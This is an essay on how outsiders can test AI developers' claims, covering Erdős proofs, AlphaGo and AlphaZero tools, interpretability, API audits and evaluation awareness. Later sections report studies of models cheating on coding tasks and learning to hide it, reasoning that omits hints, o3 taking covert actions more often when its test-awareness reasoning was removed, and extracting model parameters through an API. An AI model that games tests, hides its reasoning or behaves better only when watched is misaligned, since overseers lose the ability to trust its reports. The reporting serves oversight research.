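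Outsiders could correct DeepMind's summary without access to the program because DeepMind had released complete games, rather than just a highlight reel and an average. Later in 2019, DeepMind used the public European server to test a new version with tighter limits, which ranked in the top 0.5% of players, according to Scientific American. DeepMind played it anonymously, but after 50 games some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. TLO, by then a co-author of DeepMind's paper on AlphaStar, described the new version's play as "very fair" in DeepMind's October 2019 account.

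### The unit distance proof

In mathematics the published output can be complete evidence for its own main claim. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture made by Paul Erdős in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved him wrong by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

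The grid has many pairs of points one unit apart because many of its points differ by a shift of length exactly one, such as 3/5 of a unit across and 4/5 up. The model built its points from larger number systems than the one behind the square grid, and these have far more shifts of length one. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write that a new ingredient was to let the number systems grow without limit as the number of points increases.

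In that paper, nine mathematicians confirmed the result, simplified the argument, generalised it somewhat and found part of the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". They needed only the proof to do this. Its correctness did not depend on whether the model had solved one problem out of five or one out of 500.

The number of problems attempted does matter for judging the model. OpenAI said that it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", but not how many there were or what happened on the others. It did publish a chart of how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. The chart shows how reliably they solve that one problem, which OpenAI singled out because a model had already solved it, so it is no guide to their success rate on other problems.

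The announcement also left some uncertainty about human help. Alon and colleagues note that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The phrase describes the successful response, so readers can't tell from it how many responses OpenAI had collected before it.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao criticises companies for announcing successes but not failures, and for often leaving out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. OpenAI's next release, in August 2026, was what it called "a selection of ten results" (quoted by Human Progress). All ten came with proofs that a computer could check, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed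 out that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt cost $2,000 and one in ten succeeded, each solution would have cost about $20,000.

### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems still marked "Open" in an online database of Erdős problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports both the total number of problems attempted and what happened to the answers. Aletheia's own checker marked 212 as potentially correct, and human mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these.

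Of those 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, eight were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had located the existing solution to five of these problems and had apparently solved the other three independently. The last five answers appeared to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. The count of new solutions was once nine, but further literature searches reduced it, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* now counts four.

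The success rate therefore depends on what counts as success. Of the graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. Aletheia produced new results for 0.7% of all 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of proving theorems, because Aletheia looked up some of the 13 solutions and some of the 700 problems were not really open. People did not grade the 488 answers that the checker rejected, some of which may have been correct.

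Feng and colleagues published the full figures on Tao's advice. They judged that none of the five new results was worth a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. A company that published only the two complete new solutions could have truthfully said that AI had solved open problems by Erdős. The full figures show how much work the successes required, since experts had to sort through many flawed answers and then search the literature to find out whether the correct ones were new.

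### What a checked proof leaves out

Many of the 2026 proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use a checker that accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the statement they supplied and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It rechecks the whole proof in isolation, so a model cannot pass by altering a definition or the checking software.

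People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they care about. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which another team had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them. When Adamczewski ran its answers through a second checker, the total fell to 144. Five solutions no longer counted because the Lean versions of those conjectures had an unusual defect, and two that the original checker had run out of resources to verify now passed. The five resemble the 50 Aletheia answers that were correct but addressed the wrong question.

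Readers need to know the cost as well as the success rate when a developer reports results. Adamczewski capped spending at $50 per conjecture on the full set. With a $200 cap on a random subset of 100, the best model resolved 44%. Success rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

By October 2026 OpenAI was disclosing more. It released 722 papers on 372 problems and said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the papers covered about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026), or about 6% of the problems given to the model. Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

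| Release or test | Problems attempted | Results | Cost or limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unit distance, May 2026 | Not stated | 1 published | Not stated |
| OpenAI, ten results, August 2026 | Not stated | 10 published | Under $2,000 for each one solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, of which 63% full solutions | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each result, on average |
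| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems | 700 | 13, of which 5 apparently new | Not stated |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 | $50 limit |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | $300 limit |

The October release gave a less complete account of how the model had worked. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. For the rest, readers could check the mathematics but had to rely on OpenAI's statements about human help. One of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure, so the average cost is a poor guide to what it required.

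Outsiders can avoid some of these gaps by choosing the problems themselves. For First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, but they had not published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten, so the number of problems was fixed before anyone knew the results. In the second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

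Outsiders' choices affect the result too. Bloom picked the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős as the hardest and most interesting that were still open in August 2026. AI had solved several famous ones by then, including the unit distance problem, so the test left them out. GPT-6 Astra's score of 2 out of 68 fairly measures its performance on the selected problems at $300 each, but probably underestimates how often it would solve an open problem chosen at random from the database.

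## Analysis tools built by the developer

Besides finished outputs, some developers publish a tool that lets outsiders explore a system within set limits. Developers also have more powerful tools that only their own researchers can use, and outsiders learn about the results from papers.

### AlphaGo Teach

DeepMind's AlphaGo Teach was a library of stored results, though it looked like a way to consult AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*, the forum user pookpooi reposted an announcement by DeepMind's Aja Huang that explains how the company built it. AlphaGo extended each of the tool's 6,000 opening sequences by 20 moves of its own, which produced about 20,000 variations and 370,000 positions. Each evaluation used a search of 10 million simulations, which took nearly ten minutes. At one search per position, a single copy of AlphaGo would have needed about seven years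 to produce the library.

DeepMind's tool let users click through openings on a Go board. Coloured circles marked the moves AlphaGo would play and the moves people had played, each with an estimate of Black's chance of winning. DeepMind had done all the searching in advance, so the tool showed no moves or estimates for positions outside its library of openings.

| What a player might want to know | Did AlphaGo Teach show it? |
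|---|---|
| How AlphaGo rates a common opening move | Yes |
| How AlphaGo would continue | Yes, for 20 moves after the sequence |
| Where a professional fell behind in the opening against AlphaGo | Yes, for games in the library |
| How to punish an unusual reply | Only if the library contained that reply |
| What to play in the middle of the player's own game | No |
| Why a move is good | No, only percentages and further moves |

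Later in the same discussion, one user looked up an online game that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had lost to AlphaGo. Ke's 22nd move raised AlphaGo's chance of winning to 49.9%, while the move AlphaGo suggested would have kept it at 47.7%. The user could not have learned this from the game record alone.

It was less clear how much a two-point difference meant, because each percentage came from a single, partly random search. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reported that AlphaGo's preferred move did not always have the highest percentage, and that a second search might have picked a different move of similar value. Users had to guess how large a difference mattered. One trusted gaps of 3 percentage points, while another thought 4 points could still be within the margin of error. Common human moves were often only about one point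 below AlphaGo's choice. Anyone with the program could have determined which differences mattered by repeating the search many times on the same position and measuring the spread.

DeepMind's choice of openings also limited what users could learn. The Go writer John Fairbairn followed AlphaGo's first two recommended moves and found 11 human replies in the tool. A database of about 90,000 professional games had 21 replies to the same moves: ten of those 11, plus 11 that the tool left out. The omissions did not distort the percentages, because AlphaGo evaluated each position itself and ignored who had won the original games, but users could not learn how it rated the missing replies.

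Other material was repetitive. DeepMind (2017) had presented the early 3-3 invasion as one of AlphaGo's most notable new ideas. A player invades a corner at the point three lines from both edges and takes the territory there, while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Conventional theory held that the wall was worth more. In the forum thread *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, a British 4-dan amateur complained that in many positions AlphaGo's main line spent 15 moves on these invasions. He would have learned more from the moves that followed, which could show why the wall was worth less than people had thought. AlphaGo added only 20 moves to each sequence, so the tool showed few of them.

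Strong amateurs still found uses for the tool. One was David Wu, known online as lightvector, who later wrote the open engine KataGo. He found playable moves he would never have considered and others he had wrongly rejected. He gave some weight to percentages below 40% or above 60%, because in those cases he usually disliked the losing side's position too.

Professionals studied the openings closely enough to memorise them. When the tool came out, Ke said he would "learn the game from scratch", according to Yicai Global. Two weeks later, after winning a tournament, he said his opponent had learned the tool's variations by heart. According to a translation posted by a user in the AlphaGo Teach discussion, Ke said he had considered his own openings ahead of their time but could no longer gain a lead from them. In the fifth game he tried moves from another AI program and was unhappy with the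 result.

Ke's account suggests that the tool spread AlphaGo's openings quickly, but it does not show that players understood them. One amateur in the discussion compared using the tool to his early years of copying professional moves he could not explain.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's researchers could look for explanations inside the network because they had its weights and activations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether AlphaZero, which was trained without human games, had developed concepts that chess players would recognise. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

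They took 100,000 games from a chess database, ran positions from them through the network and recorded the activations. They then tested whether a simple formula, called a linear probe, could recover a chess concept from the activations in one layer:

estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations in the layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The team fitted the formula to up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They measured accuracy on 30,000 other positions with r², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a similar formula and counted correct answers.

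Some concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish 8. The team programmed another 116, including whether a player still has both bishops. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, which showed when in training and how deep in the network each concept became readable.

Many concepts became much easier to detect with probes after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the study's 2021 preprint, the r² for predicting Stockfish's overall score exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards after 64,000 steps. Probes on the board position alone or on an untrained network did much worse for many concepts, so training had made those concepts easier to detect. In a further check, probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero.

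In 12 of the probes' most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish's scoring rules did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's rules can leave out such a capture because its search handles exchanges separately. The higher ratings suggest that AlphaZero's network takes some account of the next move.

The researchers could also retrain AlphaZero. They trained it four times from different random starting points and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two networks strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave 89% and 86% to the main alternative, the pawn move 3...a6. Many players today consider the two replies equally good. An outsider with only one of these networks might have concluded that AlphaZero's method favours a particular reply, when the preference depended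 on chance.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even have detected something else that tends to accompany the concept. McGrath and colleagues considered testing this by changing activations directly, but warned that the changes might push the network into states that never occur in play, where its behaviour would mean little. The choice of concepts also limits the findings. When the team used a method that finds patterns without human labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

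"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" came with data on AlphaZero's opening preferences and an interactive display of the patterns found automatically in its network. The paper says that sharing the code, weights or full activations would be "technically infeasible at present". Outsiders could still rebuild the probes, because some of the concepts being probed come from Stockfish 8, which is open source, and the paper lists the rest. They could apply the probes to an open engine such as Leela Chess Zero to find out whether a similar network contains similar concepts, but this would not reveal a mistake in the figures for AlphaZero.

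### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Whereas McGrath and colleagues searched for ideas that people already had, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for new ones and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced the line of play it chose and several inferior lines. The team looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them:

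v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The activations along the chosen line are z⁺, and those along an inferior line are z⁻. If the inequality holds throughout, v may represent a goal of AlphaZero's plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours solutions where most entries of v are zero, to keep each concept as simple as possible.

Many of these directions applied to only one position or represented familiar ideas, so the team used two filters. For the first, they took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Choosing a suitable checkpoint eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the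 remainder, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts.

"New" here means only that a concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted a sample of 17,184 positions from human games. In one example, most players would develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and bishop and still have the better position. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster who studied it.

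The 2023 preprint names the four participants as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

The four players' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

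Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That standard error appears too small. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and worsened for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With that much variation, the standard error across concepts, calculated in the usual way, must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.8 standard errors, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence.

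The study also had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the team divided the puzzles at random. The team acknowledges that the players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help separate these explanations. The team fairly describes the study as a proof of concept.

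Outsiders could run that experiment, because the paper includes all the puzzles. They could also use an open engine to check whether AlphaZero's moves are as strong as the team believed. They could not repeat the search for concepts or examine the rejected concepts, because DeepMind withheld AlphaZero's code and games as proprietary. The team also withheld each player's individual answers for privacy reasons.

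Even the grandmasters could only see the lines AlphaZero recommended. They could not try a different move and see how it would reply, so they were in much the same position as users of AlphaGo Teach. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves in future studies, so that they can find out why AlphaZero rejected their ideas.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic has published diagrams of the internal steps its Claude language models take to reach an answer. Units in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes replacing part of the model with a substitute trained to do the same job. The substitute uses "features", units that more often correspond to one recognisable idea. The researchers trace how the features affect one another and the output for a given prompt,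 and draw these effects as an attribution graph.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between the input and the answer, which suggests that the model identified the state before its capital. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

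This test provides causal evidence, which McGrath and colleagues' probes could not. Attribution graphs need such tests because they describe the substitute model, which does not always behave like the original. On varied text, the two models' top predictions for the next word matched only about half the time. The researchers add a correction for each prompt to make the outputs agree, but the graph does not show what the correction represents or how the model decides which earlier words to use.

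Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that the published cases were successes. Few demonstrations of this kind include even a rough success rate. However, the researchers were judging results on their own prompts, and even a successful graph captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Readers can click through the published graphs and inspect the features, but they cannot produce graphs of Claude for their own prompts. Anthropic later released code for making attribution graphs of open-weight models.

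### Reasoning summaries and raw reasoning

Far more people see summaries of the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Several leading companies show users these summaries instead of the raw reasoning. OpenAI did so when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text for signs of misbehaviour. It argued that monitoring works only if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning acceptable to readers, and it did not want to show users reasoning produced without that training.

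The competitive concern is realistic because raw reasoning is valuable training material. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by one of Google's models. The trained model outscored an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Google switched from raw reasoning to summaries in May 2025.

Evidence also supports the monitoring argument. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) found that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. Penalising the first model for reasoning about cheating eventually taught it to cheat without mentioning it. A company that showed customers raw reasoning would be under pressure to apply similar training to make that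 reasoning look better. This is a good reason to withhold raw reasoning from ordinary users, but not from independent evaluators.

A summary of a model's reasoning can omit an approach the model abandoned, a guess it later treated as fact, or a remark that the task looks like a test. It can also make confused reasoning seem orderly. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it said that a smaller model condensed the reasoning only when it was long, which happened in about 5% of cases. Those cases probably include many of the hardest tasks, where a reader would most want the details. Users who see only the summary cannot measure what it leaves out.

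Even a model's raw reasoning text may not reflect how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case using attribution graphs. A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to do a calculation it could not do and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4.

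These experiments used questions that a model could answer without writing out every step. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that on harder tasks a model has to write down much of its working, which makes its intentions harder to hide. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) supports this view. It found that models followed instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular term, much less often than similar instructions about their final answers. Raw reasoning is therefore better evidence of what a model is doing on a long, difficult task than on a short question, though the absence of a suspicious remark proves little in either case.

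Outsiders can repeat the hint experiment on any model that shows its raw reasoning, including R1. If a model shows only summaries, they cannot tell whether a mention of the hint is missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary. To find out, they need the full text from the company, which some companies have given to outside evaluators.

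## Querying a model through an API

An API lets outsiders choose a model's inputs. To estimate how often the model fails, they can draw inputs at random from the kind of use they care about and count the failures. If the model gets 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen medical questions wrong, they can put its error rate on such questions at about 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. To find out whether the model can fail badly at all, they can search for failures, using each answer to decide what to ask next. Fifty failures found by searching prove that such failures exist, but can't be used to estimate how common they are in ordinary use.

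### The OpenAI Five Arena

In April 2019 OpenAI opened OpenAI Five, its program for playing the computer game Dota 2, to the public for four days. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy a building in each other's base. On 13 April the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. This was limited evidence of how strong the program was, because even a program that lost three-quarters of its games to OG would win two in a row about 6% of the time.

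Clever strategies could beat OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota program, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether such strategies could also beat OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019). It let anyone play against the program from 18 to 21 April. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. That rate includes 3,140 games counted as wins because the human team abandoned them. Among games played to the end, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the two counts by giving 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate.

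Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five at least once, and one of them won ten games in a row. The other 28 shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. If human teams had a 1% chance of winning each game, the chance of winning ten given games in a row would be about one in 10²⁰, so the team had clearly found a method. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players spread out across the map, avoided the group battles that OpenAI Five relied on, and used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. The program's average win rate of 99% therefore did not show how badly it did against this strategy.

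Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found "easy-to-execute exploits", although players had pooled the weaknesses they discovered. Fewer than 1% of teams won even once, which supports Brockman on how hard it was to win. But public access ended after four days, so nobody could find out how many other teams could have learned the ten-win strategy.

Players could find the program's weaknesses by playing against it, but they could not learn the causes that way. In a question-and-answer thread opened by OpenAI team member nadipity, staff explained that programmers had scripted some of the program's decisions, such as when to buy certain items. They also agreed with a player that the program received no information about where one damaging spell had landed, which explained why its heroes kept walking into it. The games covered only 17 of more than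 100 heroes, because OpenAI had not trained the program to a professional level with the rest.

### How queries exposed part of a model's structure

Outputs can also reveal something about how a model is built. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W · g(p)

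Here p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h numbers computed by the earlier layers, and W is a table of weights. The number h, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Each list of scores has tens of thousands of entries, but only h numbers determine it. Once someone has collected enough of these lists, every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists is h, the model's width.

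In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea on six models with public weights. For five of them, the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768 but an estimated width of 757. When the team examined its weights, they found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions, which could be learned from its outputs but not from its published description.

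With OpenAI's permission, the team then applied the method to five of the company's models through its API. They found that two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the entire last layer of both, apart from a mathematical transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. They found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for between $200 and $800 each. OpenAI confirmed that these widths were correct and asked the team not to publish them.

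The method depended on two API features, one that returned the probabilities of likely tokens and another that let users raise or lower the chance of particular tokens. After Carlini and colleagues reported the method, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

The team saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer. A model's width gives a rough idea of its size, but not of its training data or behaviour. A provider could also fake the width by adding dummy dimensions, as the team did to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

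Restricting access to token probabilities also hinders honest outsiders such as auditors, who use them to check, for example, whether a provider has changed a model.

### Checking which model answers

Users of an API must usually trust the provider about which model is answering. A provider can save money by storing the weights at lower precision or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In 2025, three incidents with xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X involved altered system prompts.

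If the named model has open weights, an outsider can run the original and compare its answers with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They send the same prompts to both and calculate

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are answers from the original model, b and b′ are answers from the API, and E means the average. The function k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from one source, and D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

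With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a modified model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's own weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A programming error or an undisclosed watermark could also have changed the answers, so the result does not show that these providers were cheating.

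Resellers can be much less reliable than a developer's own API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to specially written prompts with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Some of the published papers may therefore report results from a different model than the one they name.

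Model substitution is harder to detect when a provider replaces only some of the answers, because the rest still come from the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a provider replaced 20% of the answers at random. It also found that honest providers could fail the test because they ran the model on different software.

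*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. Its method runs the claimed model on each answer and measures how surprising the answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, sₜ is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), Hₜ is the average surprise expected under the model's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method corrects for a shared shift before counting the answers with a score z above 3. If another model handles a few of the requests, some answers still have high scores after the correction.

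The company tested 200 requests with 10% of the answers replaced. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', detected nothing after the company adjusted them to tolerate honest differences between providers. The new method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 7% of the time. It never caught the 10% substitution in one condition, where the replacement was an earlier release of the same model. The method also needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders cannot use it to check a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

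Outsiders can check whether a closed model's endpoint changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

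Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A change could mean new weights, a new system prompt or new hardware, and the method cannot distinguish these causes. The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

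Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities that this method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an alternative that uses only text and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. It looks for prompts on which a tiny change in the model noticeably changes the mix of answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly. A provider could evade either method by recognising the monitoring prompts and answering them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues point out that the provider would risk serious damage to its reputation if anyone noticed.

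### Safeguards, limits and test setups

Even with the right model, an API may not show everything the model can do. When a model won't explain how to make a weapon, an ordinary user often can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or gave an answer that a filter blocked. Charnock and colleagues describe giving evaluators versions without refusal training, the option to switch off filters, and the model's raw reasoning. This access can help evaluators distinguish a refusal from a real inability.

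Limits on the number of requests weaken the claims an evaluator can make about how rarely a model fails. By the rule of three, a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs requires 30,000 runs without a failure, which would take a month at a limit of 1,000 runs a day. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. At the same limit, they could have completed 7,000 runs, which, without a failure, would support a claim of at most about one failure in 2,300.

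Test results also depend on elicitation, which can have a large effect for the strongest models. The ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test requires a model to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which organises the test, verified the perfect score.

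The 100% score shows that the model can solve the whole test with the right support, which matters most to someone judging whether it has a dangerous ability. The 70.3% score is better for comparing the model with others tested on the standard setup. Neither score predicts how well a customer's own software will use the model.

An outsider who had tried only the standard setup would have underestimated the model's ability by almost 30 points. API users can write their own prompts and tools, but they may not know which setup works best for a model, while its developer has had months to find out. Evaluators can reduce this disadvantage by asking the developer which setup produced its highest score and publishing results with and without that setup.

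### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models can behave differently when they detect a test. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, a larger sample of test results will give a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves, but the estimate will still be too low for ordinary use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in test scenarios. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because they changed only the reasoning about tests, the results are good evidence that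 this reasoning affected o3's behaviour. The results do not show how often o3 acts covertly with real users, because the scenarios were still tests.

Reading a model's reasoning does not catch every case in which it recognizes a test. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model's written reasoning mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while methods that read its activations found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. A newer Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found such signs 16% of the time. These methods can make mistakes, so the figures are better evidence that unspoken awareness exists than of exactly how common it is.

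Anthropic also suppressed internal signals related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary API, which does not let users change activations. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning.

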